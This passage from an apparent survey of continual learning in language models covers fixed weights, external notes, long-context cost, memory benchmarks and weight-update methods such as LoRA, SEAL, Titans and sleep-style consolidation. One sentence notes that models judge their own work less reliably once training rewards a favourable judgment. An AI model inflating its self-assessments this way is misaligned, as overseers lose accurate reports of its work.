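Byrnes's best-known illustration is about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training text, then train an LLM from scratch on what remains. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, even with no limit on how much reasoning it can write out.

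This is difficult because the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without changing the line it lies on. To understand that, a reader has to know what vectors and matrices are, and then what it means to multiply them. A student who works through the book for several weeks changes as she reads, so a sentence that looked like gibberish in the first week is obvious by the fifth. A model with fixed weights has to reach that understanding again for every token it produces.

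The number of layers limits how many concepts the network can build on top of one another in a single pass. Suppose a network has 100 layers and needs five of them to form a new concept from concepts it already has. The first layer starts with little more than the identity of each token. By layer 5, the network has formed the concept of a vector at the end of the passage that defines it. When the word "vector" appears on a later page, the network can use that concept only from layer 6 upward, because each layer receives only the output of the layer below, at the same token or earlier ones. Layers 6 to 10 can then form the concept of a matrix, layers 11 to 15 multiplication, and layers 16 to 20 eigenvectors.

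Within a pass, results can't move from a later layer to an earlier one, so a result from layer 7 at the 12th token can't reach layer 4 at the 72nd. A longer textbook lets the network work out more concepts in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of concepts that build on each other, which in this example is limited to 20. The network also needs some of the same layers to answer the question. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how many layers a real model would need per concept.

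### Does written reasoning solve the problem?

A reader replied that reasoning models can get around this limit, because each token a model writes carries a result from its last layer back to its first. After working out what a matrix is in its late layers, the model could write a plain explanation that its early layers could interpret quickly. The software would keep those layers' results available to every later token, so they would work much like changed weights. The reader thought reinforcement learning could teach a model, though inefficiently, to write explanations that suit its own early layers, but conceded that current models are bad at this.

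Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, described earlier, supports the reader's point in principle, because a model that writes out enough steps is no longer limited by its fixed number of layers. Byrnes doesn't dispute this. He says a model could simulate a computer by rote, without understanding what the computer is doing, but he considers that too unrealistic to matter.

Byrnes's main answer is that the model's notes only add more text to the textbooks. On the next pass, the model starts again at the first layer with the same weights, and it has to interpret the books and the notes together within the same number of layers. The books probably contain the plain explanation already. A person's notes help her because she has changed in the meantime. If she could send them back to herself before the course, they wouldn't help much, and she would still have to study for weeks. Byrnes claims that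 no text, however long, could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a network that was not trained on any linear algebra.

Another reader pointed out that only a single token carries the results of each pass back to the first layer. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, one token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the layer that produced it holds thousands of numbers. But Byrnes hasn't ruled out that some text could be good enough, because good writing can shorten the chain. Someone who knows about arrows and rubber sheets can understand an eigenvector as an arrow that stays on the same line when the sheet stretches. In the 100-layer example, notes that explain the 20th concept in everyday terms could let the network form it by layer 5 instead of layer 100, leaving 95 layers for the question. Whether this works for a whole science depends on how much of it can be explained in everyday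 terms without losing what makes it useful.

The reader also suggested that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep and unfamiliar as linear algebra is in this example, which matters more for forecasts. The models' weights already contain the main concepts of statistics, machine learning and programming, and the reader thinks many improvements are still possible using them.

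### What experiments can say so far

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote, and nobody appears to have published a close equivalent since. It would be expensive because it requires pretraining a capable model from scratch. The result would also be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra from the training data would remove much of modern physics, statistics and computer science, and the model might fail because of those gaps.

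In an older and easier test, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book and other materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported in 2024 that the model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had used the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit of such a book came from its example translations rather than its explanations of grammar. This supports Byrnes's view only weakly, because a new language mostly provides new words for familiar ideas.

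The Riemann proof doesn't settle the question either, because Claude had presumably learned a lot of number theory in training. The proof doesn't show what a model can do with a subject missing from its training.

In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation, in which a transformer trains on records of other programs learning, in the hope that it will pick up how to learn. Byrnes thinks research of this kind confuses learning how to learn with learning about a particular task. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to find a video game opponent's weak point might then win on their own second try, but only because they have learned about that opponent. A better test would cut off the record well before the teacher reaches its best play and check whether the student's score still rises above any in the record. A reader thought one paper had shown this, but withdrew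 the claim after looking more closely at the graph. The same reader pointed to a system that adapts to new kinds of tasks, though it didn't beat good conventional learning programs.

Imitating a learner is possible when the learner is simple enough. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The reader trained it on games of 50 rounds, but it kept learning until round 100. The method only has to store the number of tries and the average payout for each machine, which is far less information than the weights of a deep Q network.

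LLMs can already finish programming jobs that take a person a whole day and require that person to learn an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes doesn't count this as evidence that LLMs learn on the job, because they train on billions of lines of code, which would take a person about a hundred years to read around the clock. Someone who had read that much could do the job by combining familiar pieces in a new way. This is plausible, but it makes his position hard to test on ordinary work, because almost any success could be explained as recombination. A test needs a subject that the training data doesn't contain, so the experiment with linear algebra would be worth the expense.

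### Forgetting may not be the main problem

If fixed weights aren't enough, the obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. The traditional objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers worried too much about forgetting, partly because they studied small networks, some with only a few layers.

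Larger models forget less, partly because in a wider network the changes that a new task requires overlap less with those that earlier tasks depended on. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, especially in larger models. Even when performance on an old task drops, much of the knowledge often remains in the earlier layers, and retraining the output layer can recover it. Lampinen also points out that the successive stages of an LLM's training differ greatly, and that the process wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before.

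He thinks the more serious gap is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may also improve her understanding of the earlier ones. LLMs have been trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as one would expect from that much training. They often learn a new task well within the context window, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge beyond it.

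Lampinen sees two possible ways forward. It may be enough to combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them when useful and eventually trains on them. In that case, the main obstacles are practical, such as the cost of updating the weights often or separately for each user. Or the sharp division between context and weights may itself be the problem. Changes in the brain's synapses last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime, and an AI system might also need kinds of learning that work together across all timescales. This second possibility is closer to Byrnes's view, but Lampinen doesn't choose between the two. He adds that a given goal may not require continual learning, because a model can learn less efficiently than a mathematician and still have new insights in mathematics.

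### The cost of learning slowly

A system could keep learning without forgetting anything and still learn too slowly to be useful. This objection concerns sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. If the biologist's assistant needs 10,000 labelled slides to learn to recognise a macrophage, being able to update its weights doesn't help much. The laboratory may not have that many slides, and it may change how it prepares them before it has collected enough.

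Greenblatt considers this a difference of degree. He thinks people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, which resembles a step of reinforcement learning. Machines judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training rewards them for a favourable judgment, and they learn less, sometimes much less, from each experience. In the candy-hearts problem, the model learned only which of its eight attempts ended in the right number. An editor who hears that a clip is dull because the joke comes too late learns much more from one failure.

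In a comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt also argued that a machine that learned as efficiently as the best people, using the same amount of computation as a brain, would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, or about 3,000 lifetimes. He concluded that machines will probably either learn less from each example than people do or need far more computation to learn as much.

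Low sample efficiency hasn't prevented superhuman performance in tasks that a system can practice quickly. AlphaZero played far more games than any person could and became better than every human player. But when each attempt takes months, as in running a company or testing a drug, a system that needs many attempts to learn is at a disadvantage unless it can draw on more experience than one person gets in a lifetime.

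### Ten thousand slow learners

Many copies of the same model can work at once, so an AI system could draw on more experience than a person, who doesn't have time to learn a thousand professions. If software could merge what the copies learn, one model would be learning almost every job in the economy. In his June essay, Patel wrote that such a system might quickly become a superintelligence in effect, even without further improvement in its algorithms. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires exceptional ability in practically every field, so this kind of learning is more directly relevant to superintelligence than to AGI.

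Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suggested that continual learning might work through specialised agents. They would do jobs and bring what they had learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches.

Suppose a model needs 100 times as much experience as a person to reach the same skill. A single copy working at human speed would need 1,000 years to master a profession that takes a person ten. But 10,000 copies contributing to one shared model would collect that much experience in about five weeks. If the copies were spread evenly over 100 professions, the model would learn all of them at once, each as fast as a person does. A comment under the December essay makes a similar argument about a learner that needs 1,000 times more data than a person but has tens of thousands of copies.

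The calculation assumes that experience adds up perfectly, which Patel doubts. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, he writes, but the millionth may not see anything important that the others have missed. He suggests that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. If 10,000 copies are worth only 10,000^γ separate learners, everything depends on the exponent γ:

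| Value of γ | Copies are worth | Speed compared with one person | Time to master a ten-year profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 learners | 100 times faster | 5 weeks |
| 0.75 | 1,000 learners | 10 times faster | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 100 learners | the same | 10 years |

Nobody has measured γ for real jobs, and at 0.5 the speed advantage disappears. The calculation also assumes that software can merge the copies' lessons without losing any, that each copy can tell whether it did well, that companies will let a supplier use what its model learns on their premises, that somebody can pay for all the computation, and that there are enough separate opportunities to practise. The comment under Patel's essay gives winning a war as an exception to this last assumption, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

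Pooling doesn't help with the specifics of one workplace, either. Ten thousand copies could together make a model an outstanding podcast editor in general. But only one copy works for Patel, and it would still need 100 times as long as a human editor to learn his preferences, unless its general skill helped it learn them faster. Lampinen finds current models weakest at this kind of cumulative learning.

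The hardest case for pooling is creating a new science, which Bostrom's definition also requires. Enough copies searching in parallel may find the next idea quickly. But if each idea depends on the one before, as eigenvectors depend on matrices, the model has to learn each new idea before any copy can start looking for the next.

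## 2025 to 2026: memory kept outside the weights

Today's chatbots can remember a user from one conversation to the next without changing their weights. The harness saves text in a file or database and later puts some of it back into the context window. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to Leonard, the hero of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Some researchers think better notes and longer context windows will make up for fixed weights in almost every job. Others think notes can preserve the facts a system learns but not the skills it develops.

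### Retrieval, notes and summaries

Suppose a podcaster has used an LLM agent as an editor for a year. The record of its work is far too long for the context window, so the harness has to select from it. It can use retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020. Software cuts the record into passages, and a small network turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When the podcaster asks for a clip from an interview with an economist, the software computes an embedding of the request, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and pastes them into the context window.

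This method can miss a useful passage that doesn't resemble the request. For example, the podcaster may have complained in March that a clip about chess took too long to get to the joke. That complaint would help with the economist too, but its embedding is closer to other text about chess than to the request.

The model can also write notes. At the end of a job, the harness prompts it to record what a fresh copy would need, such as "Start the clip no more than ten seconds before the joke." The harness loads short notes at the start of every session, and the model can open longer ones when it needs them. The model therefore receives the note about jokes whatever the request, provided it identified the lesson in March.

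A single job can also outgrow the context window. Before that happens, the harness has the model summarize its work, then clears the context and restarts with the instructions and the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out the reason for a decision, the model may later reverse that decision, as happened to Patel with Claude Code.

### The cost of keeping everything in context

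With a long enough context window, the harness wouldn't have to leave anything out. The main obstacle is computer memory. To produce a new token, each layer of a transformer draws on all the earlier tokens in the context. The software avoids repeating calculations for those tokens by storing two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. The layer compares the new token with the stored keys to determine how relevant each earlier token is, then combines the values, weighted by relevance.

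Consider a model with 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. Counting both the key and the value, one token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take up about 330 GB, although the text itself would fit into about 4 MB.

Meta's Llama 3 70B has these dimensions, and its 70 billion weights take up about 140 GB at 2 bytes each. The cache would exceed that at about 430,000 tokens. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so ten conversations of a million tokens each would need 3.3 TB of cache. Some newer models shrink the cache by using full attention in only some of their layers. It still grows with every token, as Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) points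 out. Baseten sells hosting for specialised models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

A large cache also slows the model, because the hardware has to read it for each new token. At a million tokens, the example model reads about 470 GB per token for a single user, compared with 140 GB at the start. On leading open models, late tokens can cost up to seven times as much as early ones, according to *You don't need long context* (2026).

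Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much context a job would require. A person who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks at the speed of speech processes roughly 100,000 tokens daily, or about 35 million a year. The paper's example model would need an 11 TB cache to hold a year of them. Screenshots taken twice a second, at 250 tokens each, would use a million tokens in about half an hour. Eight months of continuous recording would take 10 billion tokens, or 3,300 TB of cache. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but didn't release it because it cost too much to run.

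### How well models use a long context

A model may also fail to use what its context window contains. In 2026 models got much better at finding things in long texts. One common test hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in that range on OpenAI's eight-needle test, the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog.

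Tasks that require more than finding an item are harder. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most lost about the same amount of accuracy each time the length doubled, but beyond that the accuracy of some dropped abruptly. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder instead. Leading models did well on some of the basic versions, but all did far worse as the difficulty rose. Both tests came out before Astra.

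Similar statements in a long text may be a bigger problem than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested whether five models could find a fact surrounded by other text. When that text was neutral filler, four models were right at least 97% of the time at lengths up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them stayed that accurate up to 32,000. When the text consisted of statements in the same form as the fact, accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Statements that gave a different answer to the same question did most of the damage. Some of these models were very small, and Astra's score on eight similar items suggests that larger models can learn to handle such statements.

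A year of work produces many such conflicts. The podcaster's preferred clip length, for example, may have changed four times. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests whether an agent acts on the latest value in its memory, because an agent might state the new length correctly when asked but still cut the clip to the old one.

Failed attempts left in the context may also hurt a model's performance. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four open models during long searches. As the context grew, the models increasingly gave up or offered uncertain answers, long before their windows of 200,000 tokens or more were full. Telling them to keep searching helped little. However, hard questions lead to both longer searches and more failures, so the context may not be the only cause.

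Frequent compaction removes much of this clutter. *You don't need long context* found that leading models that frequently summarized their context lost little or no accuracy on long tasks. Their performance on software projects didn't fall sharply even when they got a fresh context after every action. But software projects are a favourable case, because the code on disk preserves most of the work regardless of what the summary leaves out.

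### Tests of agent memory

Most memory benchmarks ask a chatbot to recall personal details, and memory systems designed for them work poorly in coding and web browsing, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGym*. A more demanding test comes from Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*. They collected records of agents at work on a shop's website, a forum and a business platform, then wrote 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer, such as which steps a routine job takes there. The records for one question ran to as many as 115 million tokens. Each memory system could pass on up to 200,000 tokens of evidence to a small model, which wrote the answer. These are averages over a shorter and a longer set of records:

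| Memory system | Correct answers | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | none |
| Best simple retrieval | 48.5% | under 1 second |
| Retrieval from separate stores of observations, events and notes | 57.8% | 26 seconds |
| Coding agent that searches the records as files | 69.3% | 182 seconds |
| The same with a guide, an index and search tools | 72.5% | 124 seconds |

The coding agents did best, probably because they could follow a lead from one file to another instead of relying on a single similarity search.

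In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues gave a coding agent exactly the records that contained the answer. It correctly answered 99% of the questions about fixed facts, such as the layout of a page, but only 52% of the "gotchas", in which a new worker sends a screenshot and the system has to recognise a trap that appears in the records. Since the agent already had the right records, it must have had trouble applying them. But it ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and a larger model might do better.

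The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 work tasks written by more than 50 professionals. Each task has five levels that an agent has to pass in order, and later levels build on earlier ones. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the repairs, checks the chip's security and writes a list of known faults for customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can carry notes from level to level and from task to task. To pass a level, it has to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback.

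Opus 5's results are about what one would expect from an agent that neither improved nor got worse. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would clear 46% of the levels and finish 24% of the tasks. Because the later levels are harder by design, a steady pass rate could hide some learning, so these figures don't show that agents fail to learn.

The same six models cleared an average of 28.2% of the levels with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with another called OpenClaw. But harnesses differ in more than memory, so this gap doesn't show how much the notes helped.

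### The case that this is enough

In the interview with Patel, Amodei described in-context learning as "kind of like human on-the-job learning, but a little weaker". A person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thinks in-context learning, together with the broad knowledge models get from training, may be enough for his country of geniuses. But he also expects Anthropic or others to solve continual learning within a year or two.

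Amodei's main example is programming. A new employee might take six months to get to know a company's code, whereas a model reads it into its context window. Patel objected that code is unusual because much of what a newcomer needs is already in the files. Amodei answered that this proves his point, since the model then learns everything it needs from its context. Both are right about programming, but they disagree about how much of the knowledge needed for other jobs can be written down.

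Amodei also said that "nothing" prevents longer contexts from working. He called them an engineering problem of training models on longer texts and finding room for the cache. If models get worse with long contexts, he suggested, it may be because companies train them on shorter ones. Astra's score supports him on finding information in long contexts. But *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that performance tended to level off or decline once the training window was 10 to 100 times as long as the average test text, so a model trained for very long contexts may do worse on short tasks.

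*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes without any theoretical breakthrough. After each job, the model would write a few short memories, which always stay in its context, and detailed documentation, which it can look up on disk. Many systems already do roughly this, and the essay attributes their mediocre results to the difficulty of writing good notes. The model has to separate what it learned on the job from what was already in its weights, and then predict how a fresh copy will interpret the note.

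Reinforcement learning could teach this skill. Developers would have a model do a job and write notes, give the notes to new copies along with further jobs, and reward the whole series for its combined results, minus a penalty for long memories. The author guesses that 89% of the further jobs should be similar to the first, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated jobs would teach the model when to ignore its notes.

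The essay also estimates how long the space for memories would last. If a model has a million-token window, needs half of it for the current job, does ten jobs a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the company may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and compress them. The calculation assumes that half a million tokens of old memories won't interfere with one another, which is doubtful if many of them are outdated. The author presents the training method as an untested sketch.

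A note can preserve an instruction given only once, a clear advantage over training, which usually needs many examples. Baseten observes that an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it forever. Notes also let a company keep its data out of a model that other customers use.

### The case that notes hold facts but not skill

Psychologists distinguish memory for facts and past events from procedural memory, which holds skills. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about building designs, explains this distinction but leaves skills, the subject of the sceptics' argument, to future work.

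One reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* argued that an LLM can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play like the best humans that way. The author replied that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading the rules and some examples, and that if it also wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, the next copy would play better. The reader doubted how far this improvement would go. The reader also thought that becoming fluent in a theory developed during a project would be just as hard, which is similar to Byrnes's doubt about learning linear algebra from a textbook.

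In the podcast example, a note can say that the joke should come early, but it is much harder to write down how to tell which of 40 amusing moments this audience will enjoy. A good human editor can tell without being able to explain how. The essay suggested that people may need to learn things this deeply only because they can hold about ten things in mind and read about ten words a second, whereas a model can hold a million tokens and read perhaps 100,000 words a second. This makes looking up a note more like remembering, but it doesn't help if the lesson was never written down.

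Epoch AI accepts that summaries lose some of this tacit knowledge but suggests ways to lose less. A model could use its idle time to reorganize what it has recorded and look for connections. Developers could also train the key-value cache directly, a method that Baseten describes under the name "Cartridges". As the model processes some material, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a stored cache while the weights stay fixed. Such a cache can hold patterns that don't correspond to any written text. Mathematically, it works much like an extra layer of weights, so the distinction between notes and weights becomes less clear.

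Stored programs also blur the distinction. An agent that writes a chess engine and saves it to disk can play excellent chess in every later session, although its weights haven't changed. This works for skills the agent can turn into code, but probably not for a skill like choosing the funniest moment.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Rerunning the *Continual Learning Exam* with the agent's notes erased before each task could provide the first useful evidence of whether notes carry skill as well as facts. The exam's designers say they would need this comparison to measure what knowledge kept from earlier tasks contributes. Also erasing the notes before each level would test learning within a task. The levels depend on several kinds of knowledge, including earlier data, the user's preferences and strategies for avoiding repeated mistakes. If notes hold only facts, erasing them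 should hurt performance most on levels that depend on data or preferences, and hardly at all on levels that depend on strategy. If notes also carry skill, performance should drop noticeably on the strategy levels too.

An invented game would test skill more directly. Two copies of a model would play the same thousand games, one keeping notes with its weights fixed and the other training its weights on the results. Neither would be allowed to write a program to choose its moves. If the sceptics are right, the copy with notes will improve quickly at first and stop once it has written down everything it can put into words, while the other keeps improving. If both reach the same level, fixed weights are less of a handicap than the sceptics think. If neither improves much, the experiment won't settle the question, because the training method may be poor.

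To test whether a model can learn new concepts through notes, researchers could choose a theory that developed after the model's training ended and have the model work on it for months. Notes with definitions and worked examples should soon let a fresh copy solve similar problems. Amodei's side also needs a copy with six months of notes to solve unfamiliar problems that a copy with one month of notes can't, even when the extra notes don't contain the solutions.

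## 2025 to 2026: learning that changes the weights

If notes can't capture an editor's sense of what an audience will find funny, the alternative is to store such skills in the LLM's weights, with everything else it has learned. Pretraining and reinforcement learning already change the weights, but only before release, on data the developers chose and with time to test the result. It is much harder to keep changing them after release, on whatever the model encounters at work, without damaging its existing abilities.

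### Catastrophic forgetting

The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, and a network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose a program recommends the length of a podcast clip in minutes:

length = w₁ × (1 if the clip is from an interview) + w₂ × (1 if the clip is for video)

Audio clips of interviews should run for one minute, and the program has learned this with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The podcaster then starts posting clips of video interviews, which should run for three minutes. Both inputs are now 1, so the program recommends 1 + 0 = 1 minute, which is two minutes too short. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, divides the correction equally between the two weights because their inputs are equal, ending at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The program now correctly recommends three minutes for video clips, but it recommends two minutes for audio clips instead of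 one.

The network could have fit both the old and new examples perfectly with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. Training missed that solution because the new examples contained nothing about audio. If the podcaster mixes some of the old audio examples with the new ones, training finds it, a remedy researchers call replay. For an LLM, replay means keeping or recreating examples of everything the model should still be able to do, and training on them again with every update.

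In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in a small network that had learned to add one to each digit and quickly lost this ability while learning to add two. Large models forget less, as Lampinen argued, but small losses can add up in a model that trains every night. If each nightly update destroyed 0.1% of what remained of an old skill, about 31% of the skill would be gone after a year.

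### Turning a day's work into training data

Even a network that never forgot anything would need suitable data to learn from. A day of editing might leave a record of 40 rejected clips, three accepted ones and one comment from the podcaster. Training a model to predict this record would mostly teach it to produce clips like the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning could favor the accepted ones, but it would not use the reason given in the comment.

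The wording of the training data matters too. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), researchers trained small models on facts such as capital cities and then asked about them in a different form. One model, Pythia-410M, got 2.4% right. The researchers repeated the training with the same examples but shifted the model's internal state toward the state that another form of the question produces. Accuracy rose to 94.3%, although they hadn't used the test question to compute the shift. A random shift raised it only to 10%. So a model's weights can contain a fact that the model fails to produce when someone words the question differently.

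### Low-rank adaptation

Many attempts to make updates cheap rely on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A layer of an LLM might contain a matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has as many entries as W, but training adjusts only the 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers in B and A, 1/128 as many. This limits the correction to 16 parts, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input by adding one fixed pattern to the output.

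The pair of matrices is called an adapter, and removing it restores the original model exactly. Forgetting is therefore reversible, but it can still happen while the adapter is attached, because the adapter affects everything that passes through the layer. Dan Biderman and colleagues summarized the trade-off in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

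In June 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published SEAL, a method that addresses the data problem. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of statements that follow from the passage. For a paragraph about a historic city, these might cover its location, age and cultural role, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*. Software trains an adapter on the statements, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it the text.

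The model writes several self-edits for each passage, and an outer loop trains it on the ones that led to better answers. Over time, the model gets better at writing material it can learn from.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Without training on the passages, the model answered about 33% of the questions correctly. Training on the passages alone raised this to 33.5%. When the training data also included statements the model had written about the passages, the score was 39.7% before the outer loop and 47.0% after two rounds of it. Using statements by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%, which suggests that the form of the data mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote it.

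SEAL doesn't solve forgetting, though. When Zweiger's group applied self-edits one after another, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages. The outer loop is also slow, because evaluating each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds of training and testing. It also requires questions with known answers, which a podcaster's comment doesn't provide.

### Doc-to-LoRA: an adapter in one pass

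*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a document as input and outputs the weights of an adapter. This avoids training a new adapter for each document.

To train the hypernetwork, the researchers have an LLM answer questions with the document in its context window. The same LLM then answers them without the document but with the hypernetwork's adapter attached. The training algorithm adjusts the hypernetwork to make the two sets of answers as similar as possible. This training takes a lot of compute, but developers only have to do it once. After that, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new document in a single pass, and the LLM can answer questions about the document without storing a key-value cache for it.

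In a test that hid one piece of information in a long text, the method was nearly perfect on texts more than four times as long as the LLM's context window. The method is a good way to store what a document contains. But the hypernetwork learns to reproduce the effect of having the document in context, so the adapter is unlikely to supply a skill that the LLM couldn't have learned from reading the text.

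### Titans and Hope

A group at Google has built weight changes into the network itself. Its Titans design, from the turn of 2025, adds a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. As in an ordinary transformer, each token yields a key *k* and a value *v*. Instead of adding them to an ever-longer list, the software trains the memory network M to output the value when it receives the key. The error is

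ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The size of the gradient of this error serves as a measure of surprise. If the memory already gives the right value, there is little to change, but an unexpected token causes a large update. The full rule is

S_t = η S_(t−1) − θ ∇ℓ_t

M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) + S_t

S carries over some of the surprise from recent tokens, so the model also stores what comes right after an unexpected event. θ sets the size of each step, η sets how long surprise lasts, and α sets how fast old content fades. The memory stays the same size however long the text is. Google reported that Titans could handle more than two million tokens and beat GPT-4, a far larger model, on a test of reasoning about facts scattered through long documents.

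However, Titans' memory resets with each new text, so it is closer to an efficient context window than to what a person learns over a career.

Nested Learning, which the same group published later in 2025, tries to extend this to longer timescales. In a transformer, attention adapts to every token but retains nothing after the context ends, while the other layers keep what they learned in training but don't change afterward. The group's Hope architecture adds a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these extremes. One block might update after every 100 tokens, the next after every 10,000 and a third after every million. Each update combines all the corrections since that block's previous update, so the slowest block should mostly learn what recurs. This resembles Lampinen's second way forward, learning on many timescales at once.

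The largest Hope model in the original paper had 1.3 billion parameters. It did somewhat better than an ordinary transformer of the same size at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. This result shows that the design works, but not that it can learn a profession.

### Sleep and dreaming

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), that Hope only postpones forgetting. It has to fit new knowledge into the same number of weights, and it can still lose old knowledge when all its blocks update at once. They propose alternating between a waking phase, in which the model takes in new data, and a sleep phase, in which it reorganizes what it has learned. Two of them presented the idea in a Google Research blog post, *The sleep framework*, on 27 October 2026.

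The first stage of sleep is consolidation. Before a fast block overwrites its contents, the software switches on some unused weights in a slower block. The network without the new weights acts as a teacher for the network with them. The student writes text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. It also tries to continue passages the teacher has written, and gets a higher reward the closer it comes to the teacher's text. The group calls this knowledge seeding. Developers usually use such methods to compress a large model into a small one, but here the student is larger than the teacher, so new knowledge goes into the new weights and the old weights can stay mostly unchanged.

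In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material, emphasizing what it learned recently, and trains on it with reinforcement learning. The software also combines randomly chosen parts of the network that wouldn't normally work together, which is meant to connect different subjects.

Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped with learning facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and learning a series of tasks. Two features may cause trouble over a longer period. The network needs new weights as it consolidates. Also, no person checks its dreams, so an error that enters the slow weights could reappear in later practice material.

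### Which method suits which change

These methods are hard to compare because each group tests its own differently. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same tests, mostly using Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE rewrite the prompt or a file of advice without changing the weights. SFT is ordinary training on examples. SDFT is similar but uses the model's previous version as a teacher, which keeps the new version close to the old one. SDPO also relies on the previous version. GRPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, and Cartridges are the trained caches mentioned earlier. In-place TTT changes some weights for a single input and then resets them.

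| What changes | Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT, SDPO | GEPA, ACE |
| Single facts | Wikipedia entries that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO | SDFT, SDPO |
| Slow trends | Company filings from 2015 to 2020 | SDFT, Cartridges | GEPA, ACE, GRPO |
| The agent's own surroundings | Chains of email tasks | ACE, SFT | (no others tested) |

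SDFT was the only method that finished the first test with all three scores at or above their starting levels, because the old version helped preserve the model's finance answers while it was trained on biology. This does harm when a fact changes, since the old version gives the outdated answer and the model ends up with a mixture of old and new. On facts that hadn't changed, SDFT's score (from 0 to 1, for how closely answers match the correct ones) fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

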